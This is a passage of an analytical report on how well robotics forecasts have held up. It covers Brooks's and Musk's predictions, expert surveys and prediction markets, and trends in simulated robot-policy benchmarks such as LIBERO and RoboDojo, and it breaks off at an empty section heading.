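Rethink closed in October 2018. "We got out a little early," said its chief executive, Scott Eckert, according to Drives & Controls. ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* shows that there was a market for robots that work without cages. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold small conventional arms that stop when they touch a person, and its revenue was approaching $250 million. Factories did start to use such robots, but they bought precise arms more readily than flexible ones.

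Brooks says Rethink delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, and that one Sawyer in Oregon ran for 35,236 hours, about four years of continuous work, before it stopped in late 2025.

### Brooks's robot predictions of 2018

Brooks published his dated predictions nine months before Rethink closed. In the summer of 2026 he went through them again.

| Prediction | Not before | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
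|---|---|---|
| A robot gets around almost any US home, in a lab demonstration | 2026 | Nobody has shown it |
| The same, as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
| The same, as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| A robot gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Correct, 18 months early |
| A robot carries a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door, in a lab demonstration | 2025 | Nobody has shown it |
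| The same, in deployed systems | 2028 | Correct, 18 months early |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030, but by 2040 | Open |

He settled two predictions early, on the ground that the first eight of the ten years had brought no real visible progress.

His case is strongest for care of the elderly. The prediction concerns a robot that can help a person with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks says nobody has a solid, meaning repeatable, demonstration of even one. He had acknowledged in January 2026 that a few labs had shown single tasks, so his objection is that they can't do so reliably. Many companies now build light walking robots because heavy ones are dangerous when they fall, but a light robot can't hold up an adult. To prove Brooks wrong, somebody would have to solve this problem, show that the robot is safe for frail people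 and put it into service before January 2028.

The forecast about parcels is a closer call. Brooks points to a 2019 film by a car maker and a humanoid company, in which a humanoid got out of a van and carried a package up three steps to a house. He thinks the industry is not much closer to doing this for real. Today's food delivery robots, he says, need one person to load them, another to unload them and a remote operator in case of trouble. But leaving a parcel on a doorstep is far less delicate than lifting a patient, and a company could try it in one quiet suburb. A small pilot might count as "deployed systems". Brooks's wording gives him some protection, because the robot has to put the package inside the front door, which couriers often don't do.

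Brooks's scoring of his prediction about getting around a home has another problem. In January 2026 he said that no lab had shown a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a house except move. Those are good reasons not to buy one, but the 2018 prediction required only a robot that could navigate the home. Brooks also accepts that four-legged robots are much better on stairs than humanoids. A stricter judge could say that he added a condition, as he did with Waymo's remote staff.

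He also wrote in 2026 that slow progress had put the product dates of 2030 and 2035 "in real danger." He had predicted that the products would arrive no earlier than those dates, so a delay would not make his prediction wrong. He seems to mean that the products will come even later than he thought.

The home robots of 2026 give little reason to change these verdicts. Fortune (2026) reports that the Norwegian company 1X now rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. But a $20,000 humanoid that unloads the dishwasher and waters the plants "still needs help", according to a headline in Fortune's *Home robots*.

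Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, said in August that robots will have their "ChatGPT moment" when they can enter an unfamiliar home, take a simple command and succeed at about 80% of tasks (Jungco, 2026, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'*). Jungco's headline described the moment as near, but a day later Fortune reported in its headline that Wang thought it was still years away. Both reports described a moment that had not yet happened.

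Brooks's prediction about hands is the only one in the table with a deadline as well as an earliest date. In 2018 he wrote that widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years. By 2026 he saw progress in one kind of gripper, the suction cup, which now picks items out of jumbled piles much better than any hand with fingers. The cup bends to fit the object, so the robot needs little control once it has chosen where to press. Packaging companies have helped by choosing plastic bags that don't tear under suction. He thinks hands with fingers have improved very slowly and that learning from data has not sped up their progress.

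### Household forecasts that come due next

According to Brooks, the head of a humanoid company, whom he doesn't name, has said that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Fortune reports that Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, they will total about 2.4 million over that period. Even if every one of those robots went to a different American home, fewer than 2% of households would have one.

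Brooks goes too far when he says that no technology has come close to spreading at the claimed rate. That rate would require about 2.6 million robots a year for five years, and iRobot has averaged about 2.3 million cleaning robots a year since 2002, although it sold them around the world. Factories can clearly make household machines in such numbers, but a Roomba was cheap and worked when it went on sale, whereas parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025. The bank expects those parts to cost just under $17,000 in 2030. Household humanoids also still need help with chores.

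Elon Musk's dates for Optimus, the humanoid Tesla announced in 2021, are easier to follow because he has given so many. Morris (2024) and Electrek (2026) report the early ones, and eWeek's *Elon Musk* (2026), TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026) and Modern Robotics & A.I. report the later ones.

| Said in | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Optimus works in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Still no useful work in January 2026 |
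| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies begin | 2025 | Missed |
| June 2024 | One or two thousand robots work in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | Useful robots for Tesla's own use, in low production | 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies, "hopefully" | 2026 | No Optimus revenue by December 2026 |
| January 2025 | Tesla builds about 10,000, and several thousand do useful things | 2025 | Missed |
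| January 2026 | Sales to the public | End of 2027 | Open |
| April 2026 | Optimus is useful outside Tesla | 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | A very useful robot, made at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Open |

The forecast date for supplying Optimus to outside customers has moved from 2025 to 2026 to 2027, a year later for each year that passed. Musk's forecasts for Tesla's cars slipped in the same way. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that Optimus was doing simple tasks in the factory, but that same month he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work there.

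Tesla has more to support its latest date than it had in 2024. It is setting up a production line in Fremont, designed to eventually make up to a million robots a year, and expects a second factory in Texas to start production around summer 2027, according to Electrek. A factory makes it more likely that there will be robots by the end of 2027, but it is weak evidence that they will be useful, a word Musk has not defined. He also said in December that Optimus could reach consumers' homes in roughly a year, and a handful of homes would be enough to make that true. A fairer test would be whether paying customers outside Tesla use the robots for work without remote control.

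Even people who sell the technology expect robots' hand skills to improve last. TechSpot reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, forecast human-like robots for 2026, but expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and then fine dexterity. His 2026 forecast has failed by Wang's test.

In spring 2025, Brooks made a much stronger claim about hands in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, writing that the dexterity of robots fit for deployment will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His main reason is that developers collect the wrong data, with too little about touch. The new prediction partly replaces his old one. In 2018 he thought dexterous hands might be generally available as early as 2030, and hoped for them by 2040. If he is right about 2036, they could arrive only in the last few years of that period,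 unless "dexterous" means something well short of human.

"Pathetic" will be hard to score, because Brooks has said that deployed dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. But he has also named things that people do easily and that humanoid makers have not shown their robots doing: grasping an object without seeing it, and holding several small objects in one hand while moving them about. If robots on sale in 2035 can do both reliably in ordinary homes, the prediction will have failed, even if Brooks still calls their dexterity pathetic.

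## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

Surveys are less selective than the predictions of individuals such as Musk and Brooks, who chose what to predict and had only some of their predictions repeated by reporters. Survey organisers write the questions and publish the unremarkable answers as well as the striking ones. The most useful surveys on robots are the three that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, ran with colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked machine-learning researchers about a few physical tasks in almost the same words each time, and some of the dates the researchers gave in 2016 have now passed.

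### Four physical milestones

For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. Most respondents worked at universities, and they were experts on learning algorithms but not necessarily on robots.

Each respondent received four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32 and estimated when each would be "feasible". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, even if it chose not to. Three of the tasks needed a robot body. A separate group of respondents estimated when whole jobs, including truck driving, would be automated. Automation of a job required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted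 a probability curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves and found the date at which the average reached 50%.

| Milestone | Answers | 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 30 | Around the start of 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but not demonstrably at that standard |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose hardware | 35 | Late 2024 | Not reached |
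| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | About 100 | 2027 | Not reached, but not yet due |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 28 | Early 2028 | Reached in effect in April 2026 |

The 5 km race milestone came early. In April 2025, the winner of Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots took about two hours and forty minutes, which many amateur runners could beat. A year later the winner, built by the phone maker Honor, finished in just over 50 minutes, according to the organisers. The human world record is about 57 minutes. At the robot's average pace, 5 km takes about 12 minutes, compared with nearly 13 for the human road record. The robots ran on a separate track, so a strict judge could still require an actual 5 km race against elite runners, but it would be odd to deny that the milestone is feasible.

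The laundry milestone is harder to judge. Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations, but the milestone requires the quality and speed of a shop employee, and a video of a folded shirt doesn't establish either. However, the survey counts a task as "feasible" if a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it tried, so someone could claim that the milestone has been met without a demonstration, and nobody could check the claim.

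The LEGO case is clearer because the robot has to assemble any set, including those with thousands of small pieces. Flat-pack furniture assembly, which also involves following a maker's instructions, was still on the lowest rung of Rivière and Denain's ladder in February 2026. The 50% date for LEGO passed about two years ago.

The survey forecast for truck driving has a year left to run. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* reported "just a handful" of autonomous trucks in American commercial fleets, at a time when about 1,500 robotaxis were operating, and projected about 25,000 such trucks for 2030. The small number of trucks doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because the survey asked what machines could do. The 2022 questionnaire includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" (AI Impacts, 2022). Even so, a truck that drives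 itself on selected motorways does only part of a driver's job.

### How far the wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues asked every question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions collect the same information, so the answers should agree.

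Mid-2026 is ten years after the survey, so both groups' forecasts can now be compared with what happened. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Milestone | Chance by mid-2026, from people who named years | Chance by mid-2026, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 90% | 55% |
| LEGO | 50% | 57.5% |
| Truck driving | 50% | 50% |
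| 5 km race | 50% | 30% |

The two groups disagreed most about laundry. The forecasts in the first column made the milestone nearly certain by now, while those in the second gave it little more than an even chance. Each laundry figure comes from about 15 people, so some of the gap may be random. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in the much larger survey of 2023. Asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

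The gap between forecasts for tasks and for jobs was even larger. In 2016, researchers put the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task 45 years away, but the 50% date for automating every job 122 years away. This makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks. The gap was still about 70 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about jobs but not about tasks. If so, part of the gap roughly measures how much longer researchers expect physical work to take to automate, though nobody has tested this.

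Researchers disagreed less on concrete questions. In 2016, those who had studied in North America expected all jobs to be automated 64 years later than those who had studied in Asia did. For truck driving, the two groups differed by less than half a year, although researchers who had studied in Europe expected automation about three years later than either group.

Answers also depend on who gives them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports a survey that asked when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts. Non-experts expected it much sooner, in 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

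### How the answers changed between surveys

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses to the second survey. The third, in 2023, drew 2,778, a response rate of 15%. About 250 people gave estimates for each task in 2023, compared with about 30 in 2016. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond in 2023 as the average person contacted, which matters for forecasts about robots because companies do much of the work on them.

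In 2016, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. By October 2023, fourteen months later, it was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The dates for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average change was one year.

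By then the original date for laundry had passed, but the 2023 respondents still put laundry, LEGO and the race less than ten years away. The only physical task they expected to take longer was a new one, installing the electrical wiring in a house, which they put about 17 years away, around 2040.

A change in the median forecast between surveys may only mean that different people answered. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) partly avoided this problem in *Forecasting AI Progress* by resurveying some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. Their forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 respondents as a whole were nevertheless more optimistic about the LEGO task than those of 2016, so researchers can become more cautious about AI in general while becoming more hopeful about a particular robot task.

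### Scoring the surveys

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) that ten of the 32 tasks from 2016 had been achieved by February 2023. The researchers had expected about nine. Laundry, LEGO and the race were among the 22 not achieved, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also lists all three as not achieved.

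Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore stretched or shrank all their predicted waiting times by a factor of 1.5, the score got worse both ways (0.26 and 0.29). This is evidence against a general bias towards optimism or pessimism across the 32 tasks, but not within each field. Progress had been faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing.

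By this method, the three robot tasks scored an average of 0.09 in 2023, much better than the list as a whole. The researchers had given the LEGO and race tasks only a 10% chance of being achieved by then, so those forecasts scored well simply because it was early. Of the three, they had given only laundry a 50% chance by that date.

The ten-year mark is a harder test. On the same three tasks, the people who named years now score 0.44 if laundry counts as a failure and 0.17 if it counts as a success. Adding truck driving changes those scores to 0.39 and 0.19. The people who gave probabilities score 0.34 and 0.32, respectively, on all four tasks. Which way of asking does better therefore depends on whether a robot can fold a shirt as fast as a shop assistant, and four milestones are too few to prove much.

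The 2022 respondents may have done worse than the 2016 group. A reader who commented on Levermore's article found that researchers in the 2022 data had put some text milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. The commenter concluded that the 2016 group had probably been lucky.

### Panels and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

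According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), one of its questions is when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips. This is easier to score than "Level 4 by 2020" because it specifies a country, a market and a measurable share. It also avoids most of the argument about whether a car with remote staff is truly driverless, since passengers and companies already call such cars self-driving.

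Goldman Sachs analysts expected about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with roughly 8% of the American ride-hailing market, up from less than 1%. If each car's share of the market stayed at that level, a 20% share would require nearly 88,000 cars, about 58 times the fleet at the time of the projection. By Goldman's numbers, robotaxis would reach 20% some time after 2030.

Most of the panel's best-known forecasts have little to do with robots. The median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, to assist in 18% of working hours and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. The panel is also young. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat, in June 2026, of a question from the opening round. It will take several more years of repeated questions to tell whether these experts forecast robotaxis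 more accurately than the researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast laundry folding.

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Metaculus users instead submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy.

Prediction markets are weakest on the distant dates that matter most for robots. If a household robot has a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within six years, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 if it succeeds is worth only about 71 cents today. The opposite bet is worth about 8 cents, so traders should buy the contract only below 71 cents and bet against it only above 92 cents. Between those two values, no trader has a reason to correct the price. Exchanges can narrow this range by paying interest on money tied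 up in bets, but otherwise a long-dated price is only a loose guide to the probability.

The wording matters as much here as in surveys. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* gives an 84% probability to "Robots fold laundry for consumers". A company whose robots folded clothes for a few paying households might meet that description, but the same robots could miss the 2016 milestone if they took five minutes to fold a shirt.

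### The comparison with digital forecasts

People who forecast software benchmarks have a better record. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
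| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The worst, for Cybench, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill.

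The contrast with the laundry and LEGO forecasts may not show that people are too optimistic about the physical world in particular, because the two groups answered very different questions. The AI Digest forecasters looked one year ahead, knew the current score, and only had to judge how far it would rise. The 2016 researchers looked up to fifty years ahead, had no current score for laundry, and had to judge when robots would match a skilled person. The AI Digest forecasters were also mostly enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and enthusiasm helps forecasters in a year of fast progress.

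The same 421 people were much less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The first forecast was too low and the second too high, and neither question was about robots.

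Comparing physical and digital tasks within the 2016 survey is a fairer test, because the same people answered the same question. By Levermore's 2023 cut-off, eight tasks had passed their 50% date, and four of them had been achieved. The four that had not were laundry and three computer games, which involve no physical contact. Six tasks were achieved before their 50% date, and all six were software.

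The surveyed researchers expected machines to do some physical work before advanced mathematics. In 2016 they expected machines to replace surgeons by about 2053, six years before machines would prove publishable theorems. In 2023 they expected a robot to wire a house about ten years before an AI solved a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

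The surveys therefore give only modest support for a bias specific to physical tasks. Researchers' predictions were too early for two tasks that need hands, but also for three computer-game tasks, and slightly too late for the race. A more accurate reading is that they misjudged which tasks were hard, though even this is tentative because only two of the tasks need hands and one of those is disputed.

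One person has forecast a robot test in roughly the way people forecast software benchmarks. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt. He thought home robots were about 15 years away, according to Scientific American, and expected the challenges to last for years. *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges within three months. Like the forecasters who underestimated progress on Cybench, Holson expected scores to rise too slowly, despite his expertise in robotics. His 15-year estimate for useful home robots may still be right.

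## Simulated benchmarks and their trends

Surveys and markets collect opinions about robots, while a simulated benchmark records what policies did on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers can run hundreds of thousands of attempts because nobody has to reset the scene by hand. A forecaster can then extend the trend in past scores, but how useful that forecast is depends on the tests behind it, which vary a lot.

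### Four benchmarks

In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark released in June 2023, a single robot arm follows short instructions such as "Put the wine bottle on the rack" (*Libra-VLA*, 2026). It has four suites of ten tasks each, and testers run each task 50 times from fixed starting positions.

SimplerEnv (May 2024) simulates two real laboratory set-ups, one with Google's robot and one with a small arm called WidowX. Researchers can use it to test policies trained on recordings of the real robots, without needing the robots themselves. The tasks include picking up a drinks can, closing a drawer and putting a carrot on a plate.

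RoboTwin 2.0 (June 2025) has 50 tasks for two robot arms, such as lifting a pot and stacking bowls. Each task has a clean version and a randomised version in which the scene varies. The benchmark records only success or failure, whereas the other three also allow partial credit.

RoboDojo, the newest, is much the hardest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups:

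- Generalisation (12 tasks): the robot does each task in a standard scene and again with new backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 items of clutter.
- Memory (6): for example, the robot sees an object disappear along a conveyor belt and later has to pick out a matching one.
- Long-horizon (8): jobs with many steps, such as sorting several objects into their places.
- Precision (8): for example, pushing tubes into narrow holes.
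- Open (8): tasks that have no demonstrations in the training data, so the policy has to reuse skills it learned on other tasks.

For each task outside the last group, developers get 100 demonstrations to train on. When Chen and colleagues froze their results on 3 July 2026, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. Three experienced people, controlling the same simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment, succeeded in 76%, so the tasks were possible. RoboDojo also has 18 tasks on physical robots.

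### One scale for policies and tasks

Raw scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. A score of 40% was close to the best on RoboDojo in October 2026, but would be poor on LIBERO. Yang and colleagues used a method from school exams, where examiners compare an easy exam with a hard one through the pupils who took both. They collected 395,092 attempts at 212 test cases by 44 policies released between December 2022 and October 2026. A test case is a task under given conditions, so RoboTwin's 50 tasks make 100 test cases.

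Each policy has a capability and each test case has a difficulty, both of them positive numbers. The model is a single ratio:

odds of success = capability ÷ difficulty

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. A policy whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Where a benchmark gives partial credit, the expected score replaces the chance of success.

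Capabilities and difficulties cover a huge range, so Yang and colleagues convert both to the Elo scale used in chess. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the capability or difficulty, which gives:

odds of success = 10^((policy's rating − task's rating) ÷ 400)

A policy rated 400 points above a task has ten-to-one odds of success, or a 91% chance. A gain of about 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2) doubles the odds, which raises a 10% chance of success to 18%, a 50% chance to 67% and a 90% chance to 95%.

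Suppose that policies A and B both ran LIBERO, while A and C both ran RoboDojo. If B's odds of success are four times A's on every LIBERO task, and C's are twice A's on every RoboDojo task, then B is twice as capable as C, although B and C never ran the same benchmark. In the real data, 25 of the 44 policies ran at least two benchmarks, and these policies link the benchmarks on a common scale.

This chain works only if A is equally good at both benchmarks, and often it isn't. Developers usually fine-tune a separate copy of a policy for each benchmark by training it further on that benchmark's own demonstrations, and the copy for LIBERO can be much better prepared than the copy for RoboDojo. Yang and colleagues therefore give each policy a general rating plus an offset for each benchmark, the number of points by which it does better or worse there. The offsets can be very large. OpenVLA-OFT,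 a fine-tuned version of the open policy OpenVLA, succeeds in 97% of its attempts on LIBERO and almost never on RoboDojo, and its rating is 657 points higher on LIBERO.

To compare the difficulty of whole benchmarks, Yang and colleagues also have to assume that a reference group of policies has an average offset of zero on each benchmark. Data can't confirm this assumption, because changing it doesn't change the model's predictions. If developers generally prepare policies better for LIBERO than for RoboDojo, some of the measured difference in difficulty comes from preparation.

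Yang and colleagues tested the scale by hiding all of a policy's results on one benchmark, refitting the model, and predicting the hidden results from the policy's other benchmarks. Over 61 such cases, the predicted mean score was wrong by 6.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 points for guessing the average score of the other policies on the same tasks. The predictions were best for RoboDojo (3.9 points against 9.8) and barely better than guessing for LIBERO (6.4 against 7.5). Predictions from LIBERO alone to RoboTwin 2.0 were worse than guessing (12.9 against 10.1), so the link between one-armed and two-armed benchmarks is weak. The test doesn't show whether the scale can predict future results, because it hid benchmarks and not later years.

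### How fast the scores have risen

Across all 44 policies, ratings rose by about 171 points a year. On average, a policy therefore has twice the odds of succeeding at a given task as one released 8.5 months earlier. Ratings vary widely around this trend, and many newer policies are worse than older ones.

The highest rating rose by only about 70 points a year between Google's RT-1, released in December 2022, and Galaxea's G0.5, released in June 2026. It then rose from 1821 to 2078 by late October 2026, or about 730 points a year. The current leader, X Square Robot's WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, is 500 points above RT-1, which means its odds of success on any task are about 18 times as high. RT-1 scored 53% at putting an apple into a drawer, and the new leader's expected score on that task is 95%. On RoboDojo, the leader scores about 50% on pouring balls into a vase and on playing noughts and crosses.

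The benchmark scores show the speed-up even without the scale. On randomised RoboTwin, the best mean score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On RoboDojo, it rose from 21% to 42% within four months.

Benchmarks have also become harder, by about 370 points a year. The table shows how long each one took to become saturated under Yang and colleagues' 50% standard.

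| Benchmark | Released | Test cases | Rating of median task | Months until saturated | Share of tasks where the best policy now expects 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 40 | 1024 | 12 at most | 100% |
| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | 18 | 1471 | 7 (Google's robot), 21 (WidowX) | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | June 2025 | 50 | 1524 | 0 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | June 2025 | 50 | 1932 | 16 | 96% |
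| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 54 | 2250 | Not yet | 44% |

The claim that progress is ten times as fast is less certain than the claim that it has sped up. The slow period starts from RT-1's rating, which is based on SimplerEnv alone, and 14 of SimplerEnv's 18 test cases simulate the Google robot that RT-1 was trained on. If that advantage inflated RT-1's rating by 200 points, the earlier pace would have been nearly 130 points a year, and the speed-up would have been less than sixfold.

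The fast end is also uncertain because five of the eight policies that set records from June onwards, starting with G0.5, were tested on only one of the four benchmarks. The leader was tested only on RoboDojo. Results on one benchmark can't show whether a policy is generally better or its developers prepared it well for that test. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, would have looked very strong if it had been tested only on LIBERO. Yang and colleagues attribute to general capability 82% of the distance between the five policies and the average policy, but that split follows from their model's assumptions.

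General language models give the best evidence against this objection, because nobody trained them on the benchmark's demonstrations. The RoboDojo team tested three of them with the same control software. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranks 39th of the 44 policies, while GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, ranks sixth. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November with no robot training, scored 65% on RoboDojo, according to Anthropic. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite scored 42%, and the human experts averaged 80%. Yang and colleagues left Fable 5.2 out of their fit because Anthropic had not published its results for each task.

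The three language models in the fit have an unusual set of strengths. Yang and colleagues found that they scored 12 points above what their ratings implied on RoboDojo's Open tasks, but 7 points below on Precision tasks and 9 below on Long-horizon tasks. This is only three models on one benchmark, but the pattern makes sense, because the models understand unfamiliar instructions but are worse at moving an arm accurately.

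### When RoboDojo will be saturated

Ninety per cent of RoboDojo's tasks are rated below 2758, which is 680 points above the leader's general rating of 2078. At 727 points a year, closing that gap would take a little over eleven months from late October 2026. The forecast is therefore September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028. The interval allows for a different choice of tasks and policies, but not for a change in the rate of improvement.

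Other reasonable choices of pace give very different dates. In the last row, extending a line through all twelve record-setting policies gives a date of March 2029 for reaching RoboDojo's median task.

| Pace assumed | Points a year | RoboDojo saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Best rating on RoboDojo itself since its release | 877 | June 2027 |
| Best general rating since June 2026 | 727 | September 2027 |
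| Best general rating over the last six months | 555 | February 2028 |
| Best general rating over the last twelve months | 316 | January 2029 |
| Best rating on randomised RoboTwin after its release | About 200 | 2029 |
| All record-setting policies since 2022 | 117 | About 2033 |

The slow rows include years in which the record hardly moved, and extending slow trends has recently produced poor forecasts. A straight line fitted to the policies released before January 2026 underpredicts the 24 later ones by an average of 106 points. Fable 5.2's score also favours an early date because it is already well above that of the leader from which the forecast starts. But eight records in four months is a short run, and scores on a new benchmark may rise quickly while developers are still learning its tasks. A date in 2027 or early 2028 looks more likely than one in 2029, and RoboDojo will provide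 a clear test within about a year.

Forecasts that extended trends in simulated scores gave dates that were too late, whereas car executives predicted deployment too early. Both errors can occur because a policy can improve much faster than expected at simulated tabletop tasks and still be far from a product.

Even if the September 2027 forecast is exactly right, the best policy could still have only a 50% chance of success on some of the tasks that count towards saturation. Raising that to 99% would take about 800 more points, which means about another year at the pace since June 2026, or nearly seven years at the record's average pace since 2022. A deployment date also depends on how often a robot is allowed to fail.

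LIBERO was already saturated by mid-2024, and by March 2025 the best policy had an expected score of at least 90% on 90% of its tasks. More than a year and a half later, household humanoids still need human help with chores, so the saturation of LIBERO was not a sign that home robots were about to arrive.

### Changing the scene

A LIBERO task looks almost the same on every attempt, whereas a real kitchen varies. Yang and colleagues compared results from fixed and randomised scenes on 69 tasks, and randomising made every task harder. On RoboTwin 2.0, it typically raised a task's difficulty by 424 points, which makes the task about eleven times as difficult and cuts an expected score of 50% to 8%. The same 50% falls to 19% on RoboDojo and 39% on SimplerEnv.

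In Chen and colleagues' first RoboDojo results, the top-ranked policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 22 out of 100 on the Generalisation tasks in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the randomised ones. Another policy, Spatial Forcing, scored 21 in the standard scenes and 7 in the randomised ones. A buyer who wanted a robot for a real house would prefer Spatial Forcing.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made changes of this kind one at a time. It tested ten policies trained for LIBERO while varying the camera position, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the image quality, the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction. π0 succeeded in 94% of ordinary attempts, but in 16% when the camera was moved and 7% when the arm started in a different position. Changes to the lighting and background lowered its success rate much less.

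Rewording the instructions also did surprisingly little harm to several policies. Fei and colleagues suspected that these policies weren't using the instructions, so they removed the text. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object suite. They then changed the target, asking for the tomato sauce where the original task asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. They had learned which movement goes with which scene, which is enough to score well on LIBERO but would fail in a home where someone asks for a different object.

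Policies have become more robust since then. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 70% of attempts with a moved camera, 66% with a different starting position and 98% under changed lighting. But LIBERO-Plus also comes with 14,347 episodes of data, so some of the improvement across the field may come from training on the same kinds of change.

Success also depends on the size of the disturbance. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests each kind of disturbance at three levels. As the camera moved further, the success rate of one NVIDIA policy trained for LIBERO fell from 63% to 46% and then to 29%. Spelling mistakes in the instruction lowered it from 61% to 42.5%, while brighter or darker images made almost no difference. A single robustness score can therefore hide large differences between disturbances. A camera bolted above a warehouse conveyor avoids the drop caused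 by camera movement, while a camera on a robot that walks around a house is always exposed to it.

### Scores without the skill

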